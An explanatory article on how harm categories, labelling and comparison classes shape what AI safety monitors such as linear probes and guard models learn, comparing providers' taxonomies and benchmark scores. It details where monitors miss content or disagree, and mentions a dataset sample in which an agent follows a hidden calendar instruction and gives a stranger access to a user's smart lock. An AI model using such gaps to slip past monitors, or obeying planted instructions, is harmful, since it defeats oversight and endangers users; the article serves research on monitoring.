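# How the choice of harm categories shapes what AI safety monitors learn

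## Monitors, classes and labels

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually run another system, called a monitor, to detect misuse. The monitor reads the model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags anything that matches a harm category, such as instructions for a chemical weapon or help with breaking into a computer network. A flag may block the reply, trigger a slower and more careful check, or alert a human reviewer.

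Most monitors learn what counts as harmful from examples. People or language models label texts as harmful or harmless, and a training procedure looks for a rule that reproduces the labels. Training sets range from a few hundred examples to the million or so pieces of conversation used for the cyber-misuse monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). Someone has to decide which texts count as harmful, and some errors that look like technical faults in a monitor result from that decision.

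### Reading text and reading activations

A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to read a conversation and label it. Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, is a typical example. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, its prompt contains a list of unsafe categories, with or without a description of each, followed by the conversation. The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Developers can rewrite the descriptions, but some guard models, such as Qwen3Guard, have fixed categories. *OwlSight* (2026), a study of monitors for models' written reasoning, put its own criteria into the prompts of Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, but ran Qwen3Guard with its built-in categories.

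A probe has no prompt and works on a model's activations. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are the activations. In the four models studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), each vector had between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. A single entry may mean little to a human reader, but together the entries contain a good deal of information about the text, some of which never appears in the model's reply.

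To train a linear probe, the designer first collects texts and labels each one 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The language model then processes every text, with its own weights unchanged, while a program stores the activations at one chosen layer. Each token has its own activation vector, but the simplest probe needs a single vector per text, so the designer combines them. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt; Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried averaging over all tokens, among other rules. An optimiser then searches for a weight vector w and an offset b such that w·x + b is high for the harmful vectors x and low for the others. The dot product w·x is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The vector w is called the probe direction, and moving x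 at right angles to it does not change the score.

Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation. The language model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds only a dot product. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that guarding one Claude model with a smaller, separate model takes about 25% of the guarded model's computation, while a probe takes almost none. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage. These probes performed as well as medium-sized language-model monitors with roughly a millionth of the computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google already uses probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini models.

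### Two ways to find a direction

The simpler method is the difference of means:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(comparison)

Here the comparison class is the set of examples with label 0. A new input x gets the score d·x, and a common threshold is halfway between the two classes' mean scores.

Logistic regression instead computes

score = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples score near 1 and comparison examples near 0. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the difference of means depends only on the two class averages, while logistic regression uses every training example and can therefore find a better dividing direction when the averages give a poor one.

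Researchers used contrasts of this kind to read concepts before the current safety monitors existed. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) contrasted each statement with its negation to search, without labels, for a direction that separates true from false statements. Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) extended the use of contrasts to concepts such as honesty and harmfulness.

An example with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model had only two activation entries, and suppose that the first rises with talk of toxic chemicals and the second with signs that the writer wants to hurt someone. (Real entries are seldom so tidy.)

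| Requests | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: help with poisoning a person | (3, 3), (4, 2), (5, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Ordinary: recipes, homework, travel | (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Toxicology: harmless questions about poisons | (3, 1), (4, 0), (5, 2) | (4, 1) |

With the ordinary requests as the comparison class, d = (4, 3) − (1, 1) = (3, 2). The threshold is the score of the point halfway between the means, (2.5, 2), which is 3 × 2.5 + 2 × 2 = 11.5. If a user asks how cyanide kills a person, the activations are (4, 1), which show plenty of chemistry but little sign of intent. The score is 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags the question.

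With the toxicology questions as the comparison class, d = (4, 3) − (4, 1) = (0, 2) and the threshold is 4. The cyanide question scores 2 and passes. The harmful examples are the same as before. Chemistry counted towards harm in the first probe because it helped distinguish the two classes. Its weight is zero in the second probe because both classes have the same average amount of it.

This second probe can't separate the harmful request at (4, 2) from the harmless one at (5, 2), because both score exactly 4. Logistic regression can. Fitted to these six points without regularization, it tends towards the direction (−1, 2). With w = (−1, 2) and b = 0.5, the harmful request scores sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62, the harmless one sigmoid(−0.5) = 0.38, and the cyanide question sigmoid(−1.5) = 0.18. But more chemistry now lowers the score, which is an accident of these six points. Logistic regression fits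 accidental differences as readily as real ones. It is unclear how often this matters in practice. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means on medical questions in several styles of writing. The gaps were small except in one style, where the difference of means did better in all four models.

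Researchers compare two probe directions using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For (3, 2) and (0, 2), it is 4 / (3.61 × 2) = 0.55, an angle of 56 degrees. A low cosine shows that two directions differ, but finding out whether the monitors flag different things requires a test on actual inputs. When Tsatsos compared base models with later models trained from them, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of about 0.96 down to 0.82), yet the old probes separated the two classes about as well as before. Cosines also depend on the scale of the coordinates, because a few very large entries can dominate the sum.

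### Measuring a monitor

A probe produces scores, so a designer has to pick a threshold before the probe can flag anything. If 10 of 1,000 harmless requests score above the threshold, the false-positive rate is 1%. If 43 of 100 harmful requests do, recall is 43%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the toxicology version of the example above, the difference of means gives the harmful requests scores of 4, 6 and 8 and the harmless ones 0, 2 and 4. Of the nine possible pairs, eight are in the right order and one is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 8.5 / 9 = 0.94. But a designer who accepts no false positives must set the threshold above 4, which catches only two of the three harmful requests.

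The same gap appears at realistic sizes. Tsatsos shows that if the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal spread, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between the class means in units of that spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 1.81 gives an AUROC of 0.90, but a false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 spreads above the harmless mean, and only about 30% of the harmful examples score above it. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, but the best one caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate.

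A 1% false-positive rate is also high. Among a million requests of which 100 are harmful, a monitor with that rate and 43% recall would catch 43 harmful requests and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), built for Anthropic, flags 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million. Because even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, developers tend to report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Alfano and colleagues, for instance, report 93.1% recall at a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless validation conversations.

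Even a false-positive rate depends on which harmless texts are used to measure it. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. When setting thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as false alarms on those questions, which is a judgement about which users it is acceptable to inconvenience.

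### What the designer decides before training

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) observes that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and can only infer it from the labelled examples. Every probe is also trained on examples without the definition of harm, so it learns whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. That could be harm itself, or it could be vocabulary, tone or the website the texts came from, and the training scores would look equally good.

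McKenzie and colleagues removed training examples whose labels could be predicted from single words, but their probe still rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes. The rating dropped without the word "emergency". In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), probes separated harmful from harmless requests of identical length with an AUROC of at least 0.999, so length can't explain the result. On requests from new sources, the AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.96 against ordinary requests, and to between 0.67 and 0.93 against harmless requests written to look harmful. Part of the near-perfect score probably came from features specific to the original collections of text.

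The concept a probe learns depends on five decisions: which harms get their own category, who labels the examples, which examples go into the harmful class, which go into the comparison class, and which are left out of both. Each of these decisions can change the label on a question such as "How does cyanide kill a person?"

Under Meta's list of categories, the cyanide question could belong to violent crimes, specialized advice (which includes medical advice), indiscriminate weapons or self-harm, but on its wording alone it fits none of them well. Providers' lists differ a great deal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trained one set of classifiers on chemical weapons only, using a written list of harmful topics (acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising certain chemicals) and another of harmless ones. The harmless list includes very basic or vague information about chemical weapons,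 so the cyanide question would most likely get a 0. A request for help making a bomb would probably get a 0 too, because the harmless list also covers serious harms outside chemistry.

The label can depend on who assigns it, because a question's wording does not reveal why the user is asking. A toxicologist may recognise an exam question that a content moderator would take for a threat. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label their short attack prompts. McKenzie and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o, and they concede that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes" rather than a broader one. The label can also depend on context. Alfano and colleagues count techniques with both good and bad uses as harmful only when the purpose is malicious, and their labelling model reads the conversation up to the passage it is labelling. The cyanide question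 would therefore count as harmless if it followed a page of biochemistry homework, but harmful if the user had just talked about wanting to kill a relative.

Designers also have to decide how much the harmful class covers. *ChemSafetyBench* (2024), a test set about dangerous chemicals, has separate parts for their properties, uses and synthesis. The cyanide question is closest to properties. A designer who limits the harmful class to synthesis requests leaves the question out, while one who treats every question about a controlled chemical as harmful labels it 1.

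A question outside the harmful class becomes a harmless training example only if the designer includes it in the comparison class. Kramár and colleagues trained on ordinary traffic plus "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as one about how the 2017 Equifax data breach worked. The example policy for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model, treats chemistry education and laboratory safety as harmless. Following either practice puts the cyanide question in the comparison class with a label of 0. If the designer samples only recipes and travel plans, the question gets no label, and the resulting probe may flag it, as the first probe in the worked example does.

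Designers also leave some examples out of training. *Constitutional Classifiers* excluded the supposedly benign examples from automated attacks because they were too close to the harmful topics and made the labels noisy. Alfano and colleagues leave a passage unlabelled when different readings of their policy disagree about it, but still use it as context for what follows. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, then discarded texts rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. They would discard the cyanide question, for example, if it were rated 5. Cleaner labels make training easier, but the probe's scores for borderline requests are then extrapolated from clear ones. McKenzie and colleagues filtered their test data the same way, so their AUROC of over 0.91 was measured on conversations that GPT-4o rated confidently as high or low stakes.

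## How providers divide harm into categories

A harm taxonomy is a provider's list of harm categories, with a definition for each. Providers usually write the list before annotators label any examples, so it limits what a monitor can learn. If a list has no category for bad medical advice, annotators have no reason to mark such advice as harmful, and a monitor trained on their labels will probably not flag it.

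### The current lists

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds benchmarks, has the closest thing to a common standard. Its first list, published in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), had 13 categories, seven of which had tests. MLCommons now tests chat systems on 12 categories in a benchmark called AILuminate. Meta adapted the list for its guard models. According to Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta took 13 MLCommons hazards and added a 14th, code interpreter abuse, for models that run code. Elections have their own category in Llama Guard, while in AILuminate bad election advice is one kind of "specialized advice".

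OpenAI lists 13 categories for its moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text and images for developers. Some are narrower versions of others. For instance, "hate/threatening" covers hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists eight categories for the guard model Qwen3Guard, plus one for jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's instructions) that applies only to users' inputs.

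Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has four harm categories, while BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers, has 14. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a moderation system that the Singapore government uses, matches both lists to its own categories. It also counts 14 harms in Aegis 2.0, a dataset of 33,416 exchanges between people and language models. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), which uses the guard model WildGuard as a judge, describes the dataset behind that model, WildGuardMix, as covering four broad areas: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

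These counts don't show where one category ends and another begins. Three example messages help show this: a question about how to make methamphetamine, a threat to burn down a mosque, and a question about how much of a blood thinner to take after a missed dose. The placements for Azure, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix are less certain than the others because they are based on category names rather than full definitions.

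| List | Categories | Making a drug | Threat against a religious group | Request for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 13 | illicit | hate/threatening | no category |
| MLCommons AILuminate | 12 | non-violent crimes | hate | specialized advice |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | 14 | non-violent crimes | hate, or violent crimes | specialized advice |
| BeaverTails | 14 | drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | hate speech, or violence and incitement | no category |
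| WildGuardMix | 4 broad areas | malicious uses | harmful language | no category, unless the answer is misinformation |
| Qwen3Guard | 8, plus jailbreak | non-violent illegal acts | unethical acts | no category |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 4 | no clear category | hate, or violence | no category |

Each list groups the drug question with different harms. BeaverTails puts it in a class with weapons. The MLCommons family puts it under non-violent crimes, which in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's version also cover fraud, financial crime, property crime and cyberattacks. OpenAI's example of "illicit" content is "how to shoplift". *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (Antypas, Sen and colleagues, 2024), which labels posts from X, gives drugs a separate class. But that class covers posts that glorify drug use or mention buying and selling, so a question about synthesis fits it poorly.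 These groupings could change what a probe learns, because drugs and weapons are both dangerous, restricted goods, while drugs, fraud and hacking have little in common except that they are illegal.

The threat to burn down the mosque fits OpenAI's "hate/threatening" category almost word for word, though it could also score highly on "violence" and "harassment/threatening". In Llama Guard, it could plausibly fall under either of two categories. *LLaMA Guard 4*, a page from the Qatari research institute QCRI, reproduces Llama Guard 4 definitions that place hate-motivated violent crimes under violent crimes. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also started from the MLCommons list, but they place hate crimes under hate. Qwen3Guard puts threats, hate speech and extremism under "unethical acts", a category for behaviour that is unethical but not illegal, even though threatening to burn down a mosque is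 a crime in most countries.

Most lists leave medical advice out. The MLCommons family covers it under specialized advice, which *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a set of harmful prompts in Arabic, defines as harmful or unqualified advice, without proper disclaimers, in regulated fields such as medicine, law or finance. Under this definition, the question about the blood thinner is harmless, but the reply could be harmful, and a monitor that reads only the user's message can't detect that.

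### Topic, law, intent, severity and effect

The lists disagree partly because their writers sorted by different things, often within a single list.

Topic is the easiest criterion to apply, since any text about drugs goes under drugs. But harmless texts can be about drugs too, so a topic category needs another rule to separate a recipe for methamphetamine from a leaflet about addiction. Legal status can provide that rule. AI Alliance, an industry group, describes AILuminate's hazards as mostly activities that are illegal in most jurisdictions. Annotators can look up a law, which is an advantage over asking them what they find unethical. However, laws differ between countries. Instructions for growing cannabis describe a crime in some countries and a legal activity in others, and a monitor trained on one country's labels will apply the same labels elsewhere.

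Some categories also depend on the speaker's intent. OpenAI separates content in which the speaker intends to self-harm from content that gives instructions for it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compares 33 monitoring systems, includes a question about doses of cough syrup from a user who plans to overdose, and classes it as self-harm. Without the stated plan, the same question would be a request for medical advice, which several lists of harm categories don't cover.

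Severity gives a ranking instead of a set of boxes. LionGuard 2 has six categories, and four of them have two levels. Hateful content, for instance, is either discriminatory (level 1) or hate speech (level 2), and misconduct is either socially unacceptable or illegal. For each of these categories the classifier produces two probabilities,

p₁ = P(level 1 or higher) and p₂ = P(level 2), with p₂ ≤ p₁

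so a text can't count as hate speech without also counting as discriminatory. This is sensible for hate. It works less well for self-harm, where level 1 is ideation and level 2 is action or suicide. A page of instructions for suicide may contain no sign that its writer has suicidal thoughts, yet the constraint gives it at least as high a score for level 1 as for level 2.

Sorting by effect means asking what a text would help someone do. Vidgen and colleagues distinguish a harm, which is a bad event, from a hazard, a "source or situation with a potential for harm". MLCommons categories are hazards in this sense, and many of their definitions begin with responses that "enable" or "encourage" something. A text's effect is close to what a provider cares about, but the text alone may not show it. For example, a response is defamatory only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living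 person's reputation. No monitor can check whether a response is false from its wording alone, and a probe can do so only if the model's activations contain the relevant fact.

Some lists also include categories based on the method of attack. Qwen3Guard's jailbreak category is one example, since people can use a jailbreak to request anything from malware to erotica. X-Safety, a multilingual dataset, mixes kinds of harm with styles of attack such as role play. When Abdelnasser and colleagues mapped X-Safety's 14 categories to the MLCommons list, they put ten of them under "Others".

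Narrower categories can let a monitor make finer distinctions, but they may be harder to detect. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category. This score summarizes how well a monitor ranks examples, and the best possible score is 1. It is 0.790 for hate and 0.711 for hate with threats, and 0.841 for self-harm and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The differences may be partly because the score tends to fall when positive examples are scarce, whatever the quality of the monitor.

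### Combining datasets

Researchers who want more training data often pool several datasets, each with its own list of harm categories. Antypas and colleagues decided against this and labelled all their data from scratch. They argue that pooled datasets come from different platforms and search methods, and that their annotators followed different guidelines. Each text also tends to be labelled only for the harm its collectors were studying. A post that is both abusive and about drugs might appear in an abuse dataset without a drug label. If the designer then treats the missing label as "harmless", the monitor is trained on an incorrect label.

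In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) pooled samples from nine datasets, including Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and OpenAI's moderation data, into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples. They first joined categories with similar meanings, such as WildGuardMix's "violence and physical harm" and BeaverTails' "violence, aiding and abetting", which left 19. Then they merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15. The drug question now belongs to "Physical Harm, Weapons, & Drugs", which is broader than its BeaverTails category.

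Converting the old labels directly to the new list produced too many mismatches, so Mo and colleagues relabelled everything. Three language models from different companies classified each sample as safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, listed the categories it violated. Mo and colleagues kept the labels for the 20,133 samples on which all three models gave exactly the same answer. The models' answers differed on the other 12,327 samples (38%), even though all three used the same list of categories, so human annotators labelled those. Some samples are hard to classify with any list of separate categories. In one, an AI agent reads a calendar entry that contains a hidden instruction and gives a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock. The annotators labelled it as agent safety, cyberattack and unethical behaviour. Of the unsafe samples, 35% have more than one category.

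Existing guard models did badly on the new categories. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful according to the labels) and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Before any further training, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 80% on the safe/unsafe decision, but its average F1 across categories was only 27%. Fine-tuning on GuardZoo's labels raised these scores to 91% and 71%, and raised Llama Guard 3's category score from 4% to 69%. Much of the initial failure therefore occurred because the models had learned other lists of categories, which lacked some of GuardZoo's.

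Relabelling did not remove every difference between the sources, though. Mo and colleagues kept two datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data, out of training. On these, the fine-tuned Qwen3Guard model's F1 for unsafe content fell from 91% to 37%, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 90% to 66%. Both models had already learned GuardZoo's list, so something else caused the drop, perhaps the style of the conversations or a lower share of unsafe examples, which lowers F1 by itself.

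Tan and colleagues only wanted to compare LionGuard 2 with other systems, so they used a simpler method. They mapped every provider's categories to their own six categories and levels. OpenAI's "illicit" and BeaverTails' class for drugs and weapons both map to illegal misconduct, while Llama Guard's "violent crimes" maps to both violence and illegal misconduct. They left out categories with no counterpart, including specialized advice and privacy.

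Some of the resulting scores reflect the mapping more than the monitors' performance. Llama Guard 4 has no category for insults, so Tan and colleagues mapped its nearest category, defamation, to insults. Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.6% for insults on BeaverTails. They also mapped BeaverTails' "hate speech, offensive language" label to insults. A threat against a mosque with that label therefore counts as an insult, and if Llama Guard 4 correctly flags it as hate, it is still marked as having missed an insult. Its overall safe/unsafe score on the same dataset was 67%, because a flag in any of the six categories is enough to count as unsafe.

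Waibl and colleagues considered existing lists of harm categories for BELLS-O but rejected them. Some had more than 50 categories, and others left out too much. Some divided harms unevenly, with several categories for cyberattacks but only one covering assault, drug offences and harassment. Most were better suited to training than evaluation. Their own list has 11 categories and covers three of the systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The drug question would most likely go under "illegal activities".

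Lopsided lists affect a monitor's overall score because designers often use the same number of examples for each category, as BELLS-O does with 100. Suppose a benchmark had four cyber categories and a single category covering assault, drugs and harassment. A monitor that catches 95% of the cyber prompts and 50% of the others would score (4 × 95 + 50) / 5 = 86%. If the benchmark instead had one cyber category and separate categories for assault, drugs and harassment, the same monitor would score (95 + 3 × 50) / 4 = 61%.

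The same thing can happen in training. With equal numbers from each of K categories, the average of the harmful class is

mean(harmful) = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K) / K

where each m is the average activation of one category. If the designer divides cyber misuse into four categories and samples each equally, cyber misuse has four terms in this sum, and a difference-of-means direction turns towards it. Tan and colleagues partly balanced their training data in this way, by removing examples from the larger categories.

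Researchers tend to drop medical advice when they adapt a list of harm categories. Indira Saravanan and Fraser started from AILuminate's categories but dropped specialized advice, which they consider poorly defined and highly dependent on context. Abdelnasser and colleagues also dropped it. A disclaimer can make such advice safe under the MLCommons guidelines, and they found that current guard models can't reliably judge disclaimers. In these two projects and in Tan and colleagues' mapping, a monitor's performance on bad medical advice has no effect on its score. Each decision is reasonable for its own purpose, but together they leave developers of medical chatbots with little information about how well monitors catch such advice.

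### How far monitors and benchmarks disagree

The Qwen Team plotted the precision and recall of several guard models on four benchmarks and found that the benchmarks follow inconsistent policies. WildGuard matches the labels in Aegis well but flags too much by the standards of OpenAI's moderation dataset. The F1 scores show how much this can affect a comparison:

| Guard model | Aegis | OpenAI moderation data |
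|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89.4% | 72.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 70.3% | 82.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.5% | 79.5% |

WildGuard scores 19 points higher than ShieldGemma on Aegis but 10 points lower on OpenAI's data, so a comparison on only one of these datasets would be misleading. The inconsistency is greater for users' prompts than for models' responses. The Qwen Team guesses that some providers let borderline prompts through and rely on the model to answer safely, while others prefer to block them.

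Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application (Aegis 2.0 has a comparable label, "Needs Caution"). Too few examples were labelled "controversial" at first, so the Qwen Team relabelled the training data to get more. They split the data in half and trained two models on each half, varying the share of safe examples so that one model was inclined to predict "safe" and the other "unsafe". Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and texts on which its two models disagreed became "controversial". The label therefore marks texts close to the boundary between safe and unsafe in the original training labels, and these might be quite different from the texts that people in different countries would disagree about.

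Developers can run Qwen3Guard in a strict mode, which treats content labeled "controversial" as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. In a comparison using the 4-billion-parameter model, a version without the "controversial" label scored 86% on Aegis and 70% on OpenAI's data. With the label, strict mode scored 91% and 68%, and loose mode scored 75% and 80%. Each mode beat the version without the label on one benchmark and did worse on the other, so developers gain a good deal from having both modes if they know which policy applies.

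The Qwen Team reports a headline average F1 of 90.0% on English prompts for its largest model, but this uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Strict mode alone averages 86.2% and loose mode 86.3%, slightly below the 87.0% of an older competitor, PolyGuard. Developers have to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels for their future traffic, so the single-mode figures are a better guide for anyone with mixed uses.

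Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured disagreement between monitors directly. They wanted to know whether language models give more dangerous answers when they can consult documents. Five models answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions, and three guard models judged the answers: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and the smallest ShieldGemma. Agreement between two judges is usually reported as kappa,

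κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama Guard and WildGuard reached 0.66, while ShieldGemma reached only 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two.

Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of the answers overall and WildGuard flagged 19.6%. Two judges with those rates would agree on about 72% of answers by chance, so a kappa of 0.66 means they agreed on roughly 90%. The remaining 10% is a lot of disagreement given how few answers each one flagged.

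The disagreements differ by subject. The figures below are the share of answers that each judge flagged.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 2B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Drugs | 15.0% | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
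| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |

ShieldGemma's list explains the first rows fairly well, because fraud doesn't fit neatly into any of its four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material). But the lists don't explain why Llama Guard flagged assault far less often than the other two judges, since its category for violent crimes expressly includes assault. The three judges also differ in size and training data, and nobody has varied the list while holding those fixed.

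Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe when at least two of three judges flagged it. One judge, ShieldGemma, almost never flags fraud, so in practice an answer about fraud counts as unsafe only if both of the other judges flag it, while any two judges are enough for an answer about assault. The majority vote therefore unintentionally requires more agreement among the other judges to flag fraud. The broad trends in their study were still much the same under each judge, so the choice of judge matters more for decisions about single answers or categories than for averages over thousands of answers.

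### One standard or many

A common list would let people compare monitors, repeat each other's experiments and follow changes over time. Vidgen and colleagues had in mind companies that build models, companies that choose between them, and regulators who need to know whether a provider's tests are adequate. The MLCommons list partly fills this role. Llama Guard and PolyGuard use it, and AILuminate has over 24,000 test prompts per language, half of them private so that developers can't train on them. Abdelnasser and colleagues, who adopted it for Arabic, note that many organisations still keep their own definitions.

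Using the same list of categories doesn't guarantee the same labels, as GuardZoo's disputed samples show. A useful standard would also need worked examples, rules for texts that fit several categories, and a stated level of acceptable risk. AILuminate publishes criteria for judging responses along with its list, which is better than category names alone.

One argument for separate policies is that products differ in their users and uses. Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that an intelligence officer, a member of the public and a schoolchild should not all get the same dangerous information. The first MLCommons benchmark covered only adults chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, so its list of harm categories may not suit a children's tutor or a hospital's internal tool well. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic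 decisions to block.

Law and culture widen the differences between providers' categories. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which covers deliberately false claims about government actions, historical events or public figures. On the Qwen Team's own Chinese test prompts for such topics, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 89% in strict mode, compared with 20% for Llama Guard 3 and 18% for WildGuard. The Western models' developers had no such category in mind and might object to it, so it would be odd to call the low scores a failure. Some providers would be unhappy whether a worldwide standard included the category or left it out.

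LionGuard 2 is evidence that local data helps. The classifier averaged an F1 of 80% when trained only on comments from Singaporean forums, compared with 45% when trained only on public English datasets. Adding the public data to the local comments raised the average only to 81.5%, and Tan and colleagues left Aegis 2.0 out because it made their results worse. They had relabelled the public texts to fit their own list of categories, so differences in category definitions can't explain the whole gap between local and public data. Much of the gap probably comes from Singlish, the local mixture of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

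A reasonable compromise is to test monitors on a shared list of harm categories, run them on a local list, and publish a mapping between the two. A new policy requires editing the prompt for Llama Guard, but new labels and retraining for a probe. LionGuard 2 works much like a probe, running a small classifier on vectors from an unchanged model, and Tan and colleagues can retrain it in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. Labelling took more work. They compared six language models with six human annotators, picked the three models that agreed best with the humans, and discarded every text on which those three did not reach a consensus.

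## How annotators turn category definitions into labels

Annotators apply a category's written definition to particular texts, and the designer combines their answers into one label. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for the Aegis 2.0 dataset. Twelve annotators read conversations and chose from a list of harm categories, and were told to pick as few as possible. They could also choose "Safe", "Other" (with a written description) or "Needs Caution", for texts they were unsure about. At least three people labelled each conversation, and supervisors rechecked a sample and sent back corrections with explanations. Despite these checks, agreement reached only about 74%.

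The annotators labelled whole conversations to keep the work manageable, but a guard model has to judge the prompt and the response separately. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the model refuses, the conversation is unsafe but the response is safe. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models label the responses in conversations that the annotators had labelled unsafe. Giving each response its conversation's label instead lowered the guard model's F1 on responses from 0.75 to 0.51 on one test set and from 0.79 to 0.52 on another.

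Small differences in the question can also change the answer. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images. One image showed a sleeping man covered in red, which the prompt described as paint. "Violent" was still the most common reason for calling it harmful, with 28 votes, while "not harmful" got only four. Some people commented that others might mistake the paint for blood. Across the study, people rated images as more harmful to others than to themselves, so asking "Would others find this harmful?" will probably produce more "harmful" labels than asking "Do you find this harmful?"

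### Why disagreement gathers at the edges

Annotators rarely disagree about requests for a nerve agent recipe or a weather forecast. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The ratings varied most for prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One divisive prompt was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

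This pattern would arise if annotators rank texts similarly but draw the line in different places. Suppose that, on a scale of harmfulness, one annotator calls anything above 40 harmful and another anything above 60. They agree about texts at 20 and 90 but disagree about a text at 50. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) found something close to this among four annotators who rated prompts about disability from 1 to 5. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they put the harm categories in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99).

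Annotators also disagree about which of two harm categories applies. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of these (43%), nobody chose "normal", and the workers disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

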